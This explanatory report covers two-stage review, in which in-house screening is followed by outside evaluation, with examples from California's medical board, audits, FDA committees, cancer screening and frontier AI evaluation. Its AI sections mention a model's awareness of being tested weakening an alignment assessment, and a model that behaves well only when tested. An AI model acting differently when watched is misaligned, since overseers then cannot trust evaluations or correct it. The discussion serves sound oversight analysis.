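# Two-Stage Review: In-House Screening Followed by Independent External Evaluation

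## What two-stage review is and the forms it takes

Two-stage review is a way of checking a product, a person or an organisation in which two groups examine the same matter in turn. Staff inside an organisation carry out the *first-stage screen*, and evaluators from outside it then carry out the *second-stage review*. Medical licensing boards, company auditors, drug regulators and, more recently, developers of advanced AI systems all use some version of it. Insiders go first partly to save the time of outside specialists, who are scarce, while insiders are more numerous and close to the facts. The external review is added partly because insiders are not fully trusted, as they have more to lose from an unwelcome finding.

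California's handling of complaints against doctors is an example of two-stage review. Suppose a patient complains to the Medical Board of California, which licenses doctors, that a surgeon ignored plain signs of infection after an operation. According to the board's *A Consumer’s Guide to the Complaint Process*, a staff analyst gathers the medical records and the surgeon's reply. Board staff then decide whether the evidence justifies sending the file to a medical consultant. If it does not, the board closes the complaint.

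The consultant is a doctor from the community who works part-time for the board on contract, and the review normally takes four to six months, according to the Medical Board of California's *Your complaint has been referred to a Board medical consultant*. The consultant judges whether the surgeon's care met the standard of practice. A single simple departure from that standard does not violate the state's Medical Practice Act, so the case ends there. If the records point to gross negligence or another significant violation, the file goes to state investigators, and a second physician reviews it.

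The investigators interview the patient and the surgeon and can serve subpoenas. According to the Medical Board of California's *Questions and Answers About Investigations*, the board then decides whether to send the case to the Attorney General's office, whose lawyers decide whether to file charges. Most charged cases settle. The rest go to a hearing before an administrative law judge, and the board issues the final decision.

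Two kinds of error can happen along this path, and later reviewers can correct only one of them. A *false alarm* is an acceptable case that a review flags as a problem. If the analyst forwards a complaint that has no merit, the consultant can still close it, after a delay of some months. A *miss* is a serious problem that a review passes as acceptable. If the analyst wrongly closes the surgeon's file, no outside doctor reads it, so nobody later in the process can notice the mistake.

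### Two meanings of "in-house"

The analyst in this story works for the authority that decides the case and has no stake in the surgeon's career. In many systems, though, the in-house reviewers work for the party under review, as when an AI company's safety team tests a model that the company wants to sell. People call both arrangements "in-house review", which obscures that they are likely to err in very different directions.

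A company's own testers have the advantage of access to the relevant material, and their assessment is often the starting point for an outside one, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) observed in its work on AI accountability. But organisations that evaluate themselves may also be more forgiving than outsiders, according to NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), and forcing them to publish the results could make their evaluations less thorough. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that self-assessment is weak because developers cannot foresee every risk of their own systems and because they judge safety while competing for market position, which puts safety teams under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and so have an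 interest in this conclusion, but the conflict between safety and competition is hard to deny.

A licensing board's analyst faces other pressures. Closing a file saves work, and the board must prove its case by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than civil courts use, so staff may drop a complaint that they believe but doubt they can prove. These pressures can also favour the doctor, but the analyst gains nothing from the doctor's acquittal and has no reason to arrange the file so that the next reader sees less. An outside reviewer who follows a company's own staff has to allow for the possibility that they have done this.

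### Filtering, reliance and repetition

In a *filtering arrangement*, only the cases that the screen selects go on to the outside reviewer. California's procedure filters twice, since board staff decide what the consultant reads and the consultant's finding determines whether a second physician reads it. Urgent allegations, such as sexual misconduct, skip the consultant and go straight to the investigators. Filtering takes the least time from scarce specialists, but cases that the screen wrongly holds back never get an outside review. This matters more when the reviewed party's own staff do the screening, because they choose which of their problems outsiders will hear about.

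In a *reliance arrangement*, the outside reviewer examines the first-stage work and builds on it. Financial audit has formal rules for this. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) explains in its commentary on the American standard AS 2605 that an external auditor who wants to use the work of a company's internal auditors should first assess their competence and objectivity.

In AI, a *frontier AI developer*, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability, writes a *risk report*, its own assessment of the severe risks its models pose, and an outsider then critiques it. For example, Anthropic gave the evaluation organisation METR an unredacted report on the sabotage risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it disputed some of the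 reasoning. In particular, it thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, and it pointed to minor instances of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR added that it would have been less confident had the model not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who reads a report before the model is released will not have that evidence.

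Two-stage reviews vary considerably in how much the external evaluator takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for AI audits, ranging from the lowest, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judged the upper two levels not yet feasible.

In a *repeat arrangement*, the outside reviewer examines the same case afresh, using its own methods. British and American government institutes have tested AI models before release in roughly this way, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models includes a similar arrangement in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers who sign commit, with some exceptions,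 to having qualified outsiders evaluate a model in addition to the company's internal evaluations. Where appropriate, the evaluators may also receive the results of past evaluations. This saves time, but an evaluator who has seen the company's results is no longer working entirely afresh.

Repetition requires the most outside labour per case, but a problem goes undetected only if two separate examinations miss it. Two teams with the same training and test methods may well overlook the same thing, though. Engagements often mix the arrangements. Outside evaluators can verify the claims in an internal assessment, measure the system against external benchmarks, or do both, as NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) notes.

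The order can also be reversed, so that outsiders give their view before the authority does. The closest familiar example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which convenes committees of outside scientists to advise on drugs and medical devices and then decides for itself. The agency does not have to follow the advice but usually does, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2008), a study by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The FDA is not a pure case, because a committee can meet at any stage of its review, including after agency staff have begun their own work. Reversing the order lets the authority catch a problem that outsiders missed, but also lets it overrule their warnings.

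### Independence, qualification and capacity

*Independence* means that the reviewed party does not fund, control or choose the reviewer. A reviewer can be independent in one of these ways and not another. A company might pay an evaluator but have no say over the report, or pay nothing but choose an evaluator it can count on to be lenient. California's outside doctors are independent of the surgeon in all three ways, though the Medical Board of California chooses and pays them. The board tells these expert reviewers that they are advocates for neither side. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing.

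A *qualified evaluator* is a reviewer who meets stated criteria for expertise, independence and information security. These criteria vary by field. The Medical Board of California requires its physician reviewers to hold a specialty certification, to have practised recently, and to have no disciplinary record or recent complaints. The European code calls for AI evaluators to have significant expertise in the risk at hand, experience in testing models, and adequate security protocols, and to promise to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

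*Review capacity* is the number of cases that qualified outside reviewers can handle properly in a given time. Under the European code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, so a team doing one at a time with no gaps between them could finish about a dozen a year.

Yearly capacity is N × s × r, where N is the number of people with enough expertise, s is the share of them who pass the independence test, and r is the number of cases each can handle in a year. A stricter test of independence lowers s. A stricter test of expertise lowers N and may also lower s, because the people who know most about a product have often worked for its maker. Suppose there are 200 adequate experts and 60 per cent of them have no ties to the industry, which gives 120 eligible reviewers. If the search is restricted to the leading 50 and only 30 per cent of those are free of ties, 15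 are eligible, compared with 30 if the share had stayed at 60 per cent.

Government agencies and the industries they regulate want the same scientists, a problem that McComas, Tuite and Sherman (2005) named the "shared pool" dilemma in *Conflicted scientists*. They question the two assumptions behind it. The first is that the supply of experts is finite. Universities train new ones every year, but people tend to reach expert status only after long careers, so the supply may indeed be fixed at any given moment. The second is that a conflict of interest leads to biased judgement. A conflict makes bias more likely, but a person can have one and still judge fairly. Many of the 92 FDA advisers they surveyed seemed more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by colleagues with minor conflicts, though these advisers were judging members of their own group.

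Under contract to the FDA, Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007) tried to measure the trade-off between expertise and avoiding conflicts of interest. In *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, they scored 124 standing committee members on publications, citations and years of experience. Members who had needed a waiver for a financial conflict averaged 0.40 on the resulting index, against 0.31 for the others. They also found 70 possible replacements for 17 members with waivers, but judged that many of the 70 would need waivers themselves.

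The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because publication counts differ between disciplines for reasons unrelated to skill, as Ackerley and colleagues acknowledge. The FDA also often granted a waiver because it needed a member's expertise enough to outweigh the conflict, so candidates with conflicts needed more expertise to be appointed than candidates without. This selection would give members with conflicts higher scores even if expertise and industry money were unrelated in the profession at large. Among the members with waivers, the size of the financial interest showed almost no relation to expertise.

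Consumer advocates rejected the study's conclusion. The Center for Science in the Public Interest reanalysed the data and reached the opposite result, according to Quality Digest's *FDA Could Find Independent Experts* (2007), and several groups told the head of the FDA that experts without conflicts would be easy to find, according to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007). GAO took a middle position. FDA staff and former committee members generally agreed that industry sought the same leading experts, but the agency relied heavily on word of mouth and might have found more candidates among retired experts, university staff and statisticians. In the 83 meetings GAO examined, about 16 per cent of participants needed a formal decision on a conflict or the appearance of one. Expertise and independence probably do conflict, but the extent depends partly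 on how hard an authority looks for independent experts.

It is likely to be sharper in AI, where people at a few companies have much of the experience of building the most capable models. The chairs who led the drafting of the European code praised Britain's AI Security Institute for recruiting technical experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A strict cooling-off rule would keep such people away from the work for a time. The code also lets a developer that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator proceed without one, provided it accounts for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk.

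### The unit of review

What counts as one case differs greatly between these systems. For a licensing board, each case is a complaint file, and the initial screen sorts through thousands of them. According to the law firm Chudnovsky Law, California's medical board received 10,868 complaints in fiscal year 2020 and opened 1,956 investigations, or about one for every five or six complaints.

An AI evaluator has few cases to choose among. The chairs who drafted the European code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under its obligations. But each model is a very large case, so the evaluator has to choose which risks or claims within it to examine. In a separate review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) examined only the section on risks from automated research and development. An outsider's approval of one section gives the public no information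 about the others. Brundage and colleagues would have evaluators assess the whole company instead of a single model, since harm can also come from weak security or from a model that the company uses only internally.

The choice of unit also limits what researchers can measure. They can estimate how often the screen goes wrong from thousands of complaints, but a dozen models are too few to give a meaningful rate, so the evidence has to come from what particular reviews found or failed to find.

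Any assessment of two-stage review has to establish what the screen misses, what the second review adds, and what changes when reviewers are short. Wrongly closed files look like any others in ordinary records, so finding them requires reopening a sample of closed files. Agreement between the two stages may mean that the insiders were right, or that the outsiders relied on them too heavily to notice an error. A shortage of reviewers may delay cases, reduce the number that reach an outsider, or loosen the tests for who counts as qualified.

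## Error rates and waiting times when outside reviewers are few

Doctors often use a cheap test to decide who gets an expensive one. Statisticians describe such sequences with two measures that also apply to other kinds of review. *Sensitivity* is the share of serious cases that a review flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable cases that it passes. If both are 80 per cent, the review misses one serious case in five and raises a false alarm on one acceptable case in five.

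Suppose an authority receives 1,000 cases in a year, 50 of them serious. Its staff screen all 1,000 with a sensitivity and a specificity of 80 per cent. They flag 40 of the 50 serious cases and 190 of the 950 acceptable ones, and forward these 230 to an outside reviewer. Only 17 per cent of the forwarded cases are serious, because acceptable cases outnumbered serious ones by 19 to 1 at the start. The outside reviewer correctly flags 90 per cent of the serious cases, or 36, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the acceptable ones, or 19.

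### Reviews in series and in parallel

The two reviews in this example run *in series*, meaning that a case counts as a problem only if both of them flag it. Both have to catch a serious case, so their sensitivities multiply. A false alarm survives only if both make the same mistake, so their false-alarm rates multiply too. With Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity, 1 for the screen and 2 for the outside reviewer:

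Se(series) = Se₁ × Se₂ = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Sp(series) = 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) = 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98

If the reviews run *in parallel*, a flag from either one is enough. A serious case then escapes only if both miss it, and an acceptable case passes only if both clear it:

Se(parallel) = 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) = 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98

Sp(parallel) = Sp₁ × Sp₂ = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Parallel review would catch 49 of the 50 serious cases but raise 266 false alarms. Medical statisticians also call the parallel rule "believe the positive" and the series rule "believe the negative" (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*).

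All four formulas assume that the two reviewers' errors are independent, meaning that the outside reviewer is no more likely than usual to miss a serious case that the screen has missed. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that medical researchers commonly assume this because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers rarely report how the results of different tests depend on each other.

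A filtering arrangement is review in series, while a repeat arrangement is review in parallel, provided the authority acts on a flag from either the screen or the outside reviewer. The outside reviewer reads 230 cases in series and at least 770 in parallel, where it has to look at everything the screen cleared. The smaller caseload in series also allows the second test to be slow and expensive, as *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tests for tropical diseases, points out.

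But the outside reviewer cannot recover cases the screen drops, so the sensitivity of two reviews in series cannot exceed Se₁. Even a reviewer who made no mistakes would catch only 40 of the 50 serious cases. With no screen, and enough time to read all 1,000 files, the reviewer in the example would catch 45. Screening therefore saves 770 readings but loses nine serious cases that the reviewer would have caught. For this reason, designers of medical test sequences usually put a highly sensitive test first and use the later test to rule out false alarms.

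### Capacity for 100 cases

Suppose the outside reviewer has time for only 100 cases. The authority could abandon the screen and send 100 cases at random, send a random 100 of the 230 flagged cases, or tell its staff to flag a case only on stronger evidence. If this stricter screen catches 60 per cent of serious cases and wrongly flags 7.4 per cent of the rest, it flags 30 serious cases and about 70 acceptable ones.

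| Cases the outside reviewer reads | Serious cases among them | Serious cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random 100 of all 1,000 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Random 100 of the 230 flagged | about 17 | about 16 |
| All 100 from the stricter screen | 30 | 27 |
| All 230 flagged (full capacity) | 40 | 36 |

When reviewer time is scarce, even a mediocre screen more than triples what the reviewer finds. The stricter screen increases this further, but only because the staff in this example can tell strong suspicions from weak ones. If they could not, tightening the screen would be the same as picking 100 of the 230 at random, and the reviewer would catch 16 again.

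The stricter screen also makes missed serious cases harder to find later. If the authority instead sends a random 100 of the 230 flagged files to outside review, it knows which 130 remain, about 23 of them serious, and can return to them when it finds another reviewer. The stricter screen clears 900 cases, and the 20 serious ones among them look the same as the other 880.

Bowel cancer screening programmes test stool for traces of blood and refer people above a threshold for a colonoscopy, which needs a specialist. In the Netherlands, the first threshold produced more false positives than the clinics could handle, according to *Evaluation of the “Burgenland PREvention trial of colorectal cancer Disease with ImmunologiCal Testing”*. A simulation then predicted that a higher threshold would prevent a similar number of deaths.

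Other modelling also suggests that modest tightening does fairly little harm. *Evidence-Based Selection on the Appropriate FIT Cut-Off Point in CRC Screening Programs* started from a threshold of 20 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool. If clinics could do only 90 per cent of the colonoscopies required at that threshold, it would have to rise to 25, and the programme would miss 2.7 per cent of the cancers it had been finding. If they could do only 60 per cent, it would have to rise to 51. In *Modelling optimal use of temporarily restricted colonoscopy capacity*, a temporary rise from 47 to 70 micrograms cut the demand for colonoscopies over three years by 25,100, or 17 per cent. The model's results table lists about 900 extra cancers and 400 extra deaths by 2050 as a result.

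These programmes can predict how many cancers a stricter screen would miss because the stool test gives a number and years of data link that number to cancer. An authority that screens complaints or AI safety claims has no comparable scale, so it is likely to know much less about what a stricter screen would drop.

A second stage can even make the selection worse. Lagziel and Lehrer (2022), in *Dynamic screening*, imagine a preventive treatment with enough doses for 5 per cent of a population. In one version, the 5 per cent with the highest scores on a rough test of risk get the treatment. In the other, the top 10 per cent take a second test, 20 per cent more accurate, and the higher-scoring half get it. The people selected in two stages are at slightly lower risk on average, about 0.922 compared with 0.925 on a scale where risk is spread evenly from 0 to 1.

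The loss arises because the final choice uses only the second score. Someone who barely reached the top 10 per cent can displace a stronger candidate through luck on the second test. An authority that kept both scores could do at least as well as with one test, since it could ignore the second score when it didn't help. This is a reason to pass the screen's findings to the outside reviewer, although a reviewer who knows them may defer to them. Lagziel and Lehrer also found that the effect reverses when most candidates pass, and that a long series of stages approaches perfect selection.

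### Waiting times

So far the 1,000 cases have arrived as a single batch. If they arrive throughout the year, a screen that forwards exactly as many cases as the reviewer can handle will produce an ever longer queue, because the reviewer cannot win back the hours lost in a quiet week. The simplest formula in queueing theory shows how much slack the reviewer needs:

average time in the system = service time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

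Service time is how long one review takes, and utilisation is the share of time the reviewer is busy. The formula assumes a single reviewer, cases that arrive at random, and reviews that vary widely in length.

A reviewer who can handle 100 cases in a year of 250 working days spends two and a half days on each. At 80 per cent utilisation, or 80 cases a year, the average case takes 12.5 working days from arrival to decision. At 95 per cent, with only 15 more cases a year, it takes 50 working days, four times as long. If the authority forwards 230 cases a year to this reviewer, the backlog grows by 130 cases every year and the average wait keeps rising.

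The stricter screen in the table therefore forwards too many cases for a steady flow. To keep utilisation at 80 per cent, it would have to forward 80 cases, and the reviewer would catch between 22 and 27 serious ones, depending on how well the staff could identify the 20 weakest suspicions.

Long reviews lead to very long delays. If each evaluation took 20 business days, the European code's usual minimum for AI models, a model would spend an average of 100 business days waiting and under review with a single team at 80 per cent utilisation, and 400 at 95 per cent. Real delays would probably be shorter, because developers can book evaluators in advance and reviews vary less in length than this calculation assumes. If every review took exactly the same time, the waiting time would halve. Models also wait less when several teams share one queue than when a single, equally busy team handles them.

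### When both reviewers make the same mistake

Reviewers who share methods or data tend to make the same mistakes. If a hospital leaves a page out of a surgeon's records, the licensing board's analyst and the outside doctor read the same incomplete file, and neither can see what is missing. An AI developer and its outside evaluator also make the same mistake when they run the same tests on a model that behaves well only when tested. These are honest errors, but a company's staff can mislead the outside reviewer further by deliberately shaping the file.

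In the 1,000-case example, an outside reviewer that read everything would miss five of the 50 serious cases. If its errors are independent of the screen's, four of the five fall among the 40 cases that the screen caught and one among the ten that it missed. If the errors overlap as much as possible, all five fall among those ten. Parallel review then catches 45 serious cases instead of 49, the same number as the outside reviewer alone. The outside reviewer's sensitivity among the cases that the screen cleared drops from 90 to 50 per cent. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medical testing.

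In a filtering arrangement, correlated errors do harm by letting more false alarms through. Correlated misses raise the number of serious cases caught from 36 to 40, because the serious cases that the reviewer would miss are ones that the screen never passes on. But the reviewer would also wrongly flag 95 of the 950 acceptable cases if it read them all. If all 95 are among the 190 that the screen wrongly flagged, 95 false alarms survive both reviews instead of 19. The reviewer then removes only half of the screen's false alarms, although removing them is its main job in this arrangement.

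Statisticians account for this by adding a covariance term, c, which measures how much two sets of errors tend to occur together. The sensitivity in series becomes Se₁ × Se₂ + c, as in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a bowel disease in sheep. In the extreme case above, c is 0.08, which raises the sensitivity from 0.72 to 0.80.

Fanshawe and colleagues describe a group of patients in which a stool test detected nine of ten bowel cancers. A repeat test missed the same cancer and added 48 false positives. Sensitivity therefore stayed at 0.90, whereas it would have risen to 0.99 if the two tests' errors had been independent. Ten cancers are too few to establish the true rate, but a patient whose tumour does not bleed could well test negative both times.

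There is much more data on language models that judge the work of other models, because researchers can run them on thousands of questions with known answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten such judges, built from five openly available models, on their ability to pick the better of two answers. The errors of any two judges had an average correlation of 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

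n(effective) = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Ten judges provide about as much independent information as 3.5 uncorrelated judges would, but this figure does not predict how often the panel's majority will be right.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models to a panel of leading ones roughly doubled its independent information, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models alone, so adding a less skilled reviewer who makes different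 errors does not always improve the result.

The evidence is less clear on whether a reviewer from another organisation helps. Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between models from one company (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reported substantially higher correlation among models that share a developer or a base architecture. The two studies used different tasks and measures, which may explain the disagreement. Both studies found that accurate models tend to err together.

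*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested a two-stage arrangement in which a cheap classifier judged answers against a marking scheme and passed its uncertain verdicts to a language model that cost many times as much. The arrangement saved a great deal of money but corrected few mistakes, gaining at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the cut-off for "uncertain" with hindsight. Where one classifier was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if their errors had been independent.

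These figures come from machines that learned from similar text, so they are weak evidence of how often a board's analyst and an outside surgeon are wrong about the same case. They do show that separate ownership and a different design don't reliably make errors independent.

### Checking the cases that the screen cleared

Only a sample of the cases a filter clears can show what it misses. When lawyers use keywords or software to select the documents that one side must hand over in a lawsuit, they check the search with an *elusion test*, in which they count the relevant documents in a random sample of those left out. An American court found such a test reasonable and proportionate, according to the law firm Hunton.

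The original screen in the example clears 770 cases, ten of them serious, so the elusion rate is 10 ÷ 770, or 1.3 per cent. The screen catches the other 40 serious cases, which means it misses a fifth of the total. When serious cases are rare, the elusion rate can be low even if the screen misses a large share of them, so the authority also has to compare the number missed with the number caught.

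A random sample of 50 of the 770 cases also has about a 51 per cent chance of including none of the ten serious ones. If a sample of 50 contains no serious cases, there could still be more than 40 among the 770, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten, the authority would need to sample about 200 cases, twice the outside reviewer's entire capacity.

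Every sampled case also takes the place of a forwarded one. Under the stricter screen, giving ten of the reviewer's 100 places to cleared cases would mean catching 2.7 fewer problems on average among forwarded cases and about 0.2 more among cleared ones. An authority that counts only the problems found this year will see sampling as a waste. Sampling can help find more problems in later years if it exposes a type of case that staff habitually and wrongly clear, and they change the screen. Pooling samples over several years would make the estimate more reliable, provided the screen stayed much the same.

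Re-reading can overestimate a laboratory's accuracy because the second reader also misses errors. Many American laboratories that examine cervical smears estimated their sensitivity by re-reading slides first read as negative, and most reported well above 95 per cent. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) reports that large blinded studies found a sensitivity of around 80 per cent. The re-readers had caught only about 30 per cent of the abnormal slides that the original readers missed.

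An error of this size can easily arise in the 1,000-case example. If the authority re-read all 770 cleared cases but recognised only 30 per cent of the serious ones, it would find three of the ten. It would then conclude that the screen had caught 40 of 43 serious cases, or 93 per cent, when it had caught 40 of 50, or 80 per cent.

The remedy is to measure the checker's accuracy as well. Renshaw and colleagues had staff glance at each slide before the full reading instead of after it. The abnormal slides had not yet been taken out, so the laboratory could see how many the quick look caught and correct its estimate of the full reading's accuracy. At least two laboratories in Wales mixed known abnormal slides in with those for re-reading, according to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme. A licensing board could do the same with old files whose outcome it already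 knows, though staff may recognise well-known cases.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how an organisation's structure affects the errors its members make when they judge projects. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough. If two reviewers each approve half of all projects independently, a hierarchy approves 25 per cent of them and a polyarchy 75 per cent. The hierarchy approves fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

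Approving a case is the opposite of flagging it, so the terms "polyarchy" and "hierarchy" are slightly confusing when applied to two-stage review. California's complaint procedure is a polyarchy from the surgeon's point of view, because either the analyst or the outside doctor can end the case by clearing it. Requiring both the developer and an outside evaluator to approve an AI model before release would create a hierarchy, which corresponds to parallel review.

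The value of a second approval depends on what the first reviewer lets through. In the 1,000-case example, the first reviewer approves 760 acceptable cases and ten serious ones. If the outside reviewer must also approve these cases, that reviewer stops nine of the serious ones but wrongly rejects 76 of the acceptable ones. Leaving aside the work of 770 extra readings, the second approval is worthwhile only if letting one serious case through does more harm than about eight wrongful rejections.

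The value of the second approval depends heavily on the number of serious cases. If only five of the 1,000 were serious, the outside reviewer would reject about 88 acceptable cases for each serious one it stopped. If 500 were serious, it would stop 90 serious cases and wrongly reject 40 acceptable ones, so the second approval would be worthwhile even if the two errors were equally harmful. The second approval is less useful if the screen and the outside reviewer tend to make the same errors. If the reviewer caught only five of the ten serious cases that the screen had let through, and still rejected 76 acceptable ones, missing a serious case would have to be about 15 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection, rather than about eight times, for the second approval to break even.

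Requiring a second approval helps most when a wrong approval could be disastrous, when the first reviewer lets through many bad cases, and when the second reviewer tends to notice different problems. If few of the cases the first reviewer approves are bad, the second review mainly rejects good ones, unless the second reviewer seldom raises false alarms. Rejecting eight good cases, or even 88, for each bad one caught may be easy to accept for an AI model that could do catastrophic harm, but may not be for a routine product licence.

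Sah and Stiglitz's 1988 follow-up, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to groups of any size and any required number of approvals, and accounted for the time each extra evaluation takes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) added correlated errors. It proved that more bad cases pass a unanimous-approval rule when reviewers' errors on those cases are more closely correlated. As the correlation approaches one, any fixed group of equally accurate reviewers performs like a single reviewer, however many approvals the rule requires.

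A further test used 28 language models on four tasks with known answers, such as checking facts and computer code. Setting the required number of approvals according to the relative harm of the two errors cut losses by about 13 per cent compared with a simple majority vote. Also allowing for correlated errors brought the reduction to about 16 per cent. In these tests, most of the benefit came from deciding which error was worse, which an authority can do before it has any data on how its reviewers' mistakes overlap.

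## Economic models of collusion and effort between inside and outside reviewers

In the 1,000-case example, reviewers make mistakes at fixed rates, whatever they stand to gain or lose. Economists have modelled reviewers who respond to money, friendship and the risk of exposure. In these models a reviewer's accuracy depends on who pays for the review and who checks it.

### The owner, the auditor and the manager

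Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986) is the usual starting point. Its model has three players. The *principal*, such as a company's owner, wants work done but cannot see how well it is going. The *agent*, such as a manager, does the work and knows more about it than the owner. The *supervisor*, such as an auditor, investigates the manager for the owner, but may make a private deal with the manager to hide the findings.

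The deal need not involve cash, since a promise of a future job or simple loyalty might be enough. In a thesis on internal control, Zaalberg assumes that controllers who work inside a business unit come to see themselves as members of it and want to conceal its frauds, while controllers in a separate office take satisfaction in reporting them.

*A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (Suzuki, 2011) presents a simple model in which a manager is either able or less able, and only the manager knows which. An able manager can pretend to be less able, accept an easier profit target and meet it with little effort. To prevent this, the owner has to pay able managers extra, which economists call an *information rent*.

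The auditor finds proof of the manager's ability with probability p and otherwise learns nothing. The auditor can hide the proof but cannot forge it. If the rent is U, an able manager will pay up to U to keep the proof hidden. Secret payments are awkward to arrange and lose value on the way, so a dollar of bribe is worth only k dollars to the auditor, where k is at most 1. The owner therefore has to offer a reward of kU for the proof, and an able manager's secret costs the owner, on average:

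(1 − p)U + pkU

Suppose the rent is $100,000, the auditor finds proof 60 per cent of the time, and a dollar of bribe is worth 80 cents to the auditor (k = 0.8). The owner then pays $88,000 on average, a saving of only 12 per cent before the auditor's fee. With an auditor who would never take a bribe, the owner would need to pay no reward for proof, and the average cost would fall to $40,000. If bribes lost no value, the owner would pay the full $100,000 and gain nothing from the audit. Rules that make favours harder to deliver, such as a ban on auditors taking jobs with their clients, help the owner by lowering k.

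### Random outside checks

Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, model shareholders who have two auditors, one internal and one external, to check a manager with private information. The internal auditor costs nothing but may collude with the manager, while the external auditor is expensive but never colludes. Auditing is imperfect, so auditors are useful only if their information is good and the manager has a lot to lose. The best contract may involve sending in the external auditor at random, which costs less than checking every case but still puts the internal auditor at risk of exposure.

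How often the external auditor needs to check depends on what the manager and the internal auditor each stand to lose. Suppose the internal auditor finds a flaw that would cost the manager $100,000 if it came out. If the internal auditor hid the flaw and the external auditor found it, the internal auditor would lose $500,000 in penalties and lost earnings. The external auditor checks a random share of the cases that the internal auditor clears, and always finds the flaw if it is in a case he checks.

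The internal auditor will refuse any bribe smaller than the penalty times the chance of a check, a condition that Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) derive in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*. The manager pays the bribe in advance and still loses $100,000 if the check happens, so will offer no more than $100,000 times the chance of escaping it. With γ for the chance of a check, L for the manager's loss and P for the auditor's penalty, no bribe suits both of them once

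γ > L ÷ (L + P)

Here that is 100,000 ÷ 600,000, or one case in six.

| Share of cleared cases checked | Least the auditor will accept | Most the manager will offer | Smallest loss worth a bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $100,000 | $80,000 | $125,000 |
| 10% | $50,000 | $90,000 | about $56,000 |
| 5% | $25,000 | $95,000 | about $26,000 |
| 1% | $5,000 | $99,000 | about $5,100 |

As checks become rarer, bribes get cheaper, and smaller flaws become worth hiding. Concealment is hardest to deter for the most damaging flaws, because the manager will pay the most to hide them. The external auditor's skill matters as much as the frequency of the checks. An auditor who recognised only half of the hidden flaws would have to check one case in three instead of one in six.

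Heavier penalties for the internal auditor allow the external auditor to check less often. With a $2 million penalty, checking about one case in 21 would be enough. Heavier penalties for the manager can make more checks necessary, because the manager will offer a larger bribe to avoid them. If a fine raised the manager's loss from $100,000 to $250,000, the external auditor would again have to check one case in three. This is why Kofman and Lawarrée concluded in 1993 that the harshest possible deterrent is not the best one. A fine may still persuade managers not to create flaws, so the owner has to weigh that benefit against the extra checking.

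The checks deter collusion only if they cover cases the internal auditor has cleared. In a filtering arrangement the outsider reads the flagged cases instead, so a bribed screener who clears a file runs no risk of being caught. Sampling cleared cases can therefore keep screeners honest as well as measure what they miss, but it has to be frequent. In the 1,000-case example, ten readings would cover only about 1 per cent of the 900 cases the stricter screen clears. Checking one in six would take 150 readings, more than the reviewer's whole capacity.

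The owner must also keep paying for checks after they have worked. If nobody colludes, the external auditor finds nothing, and the owner is tempted to save the fee. A manager who expects this will go back to offering bribes. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) found that when owners cannot commit to auditing, an auditor whose independence is fairly easy to compromise can be totally useless, even if the sanctions for fraud are very stiff. A law that fixes the frequency of outside checks would remove the owner's temptation, provided the authority enforcing it did not start economising in the same way.

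### When the outsider may also take bribes

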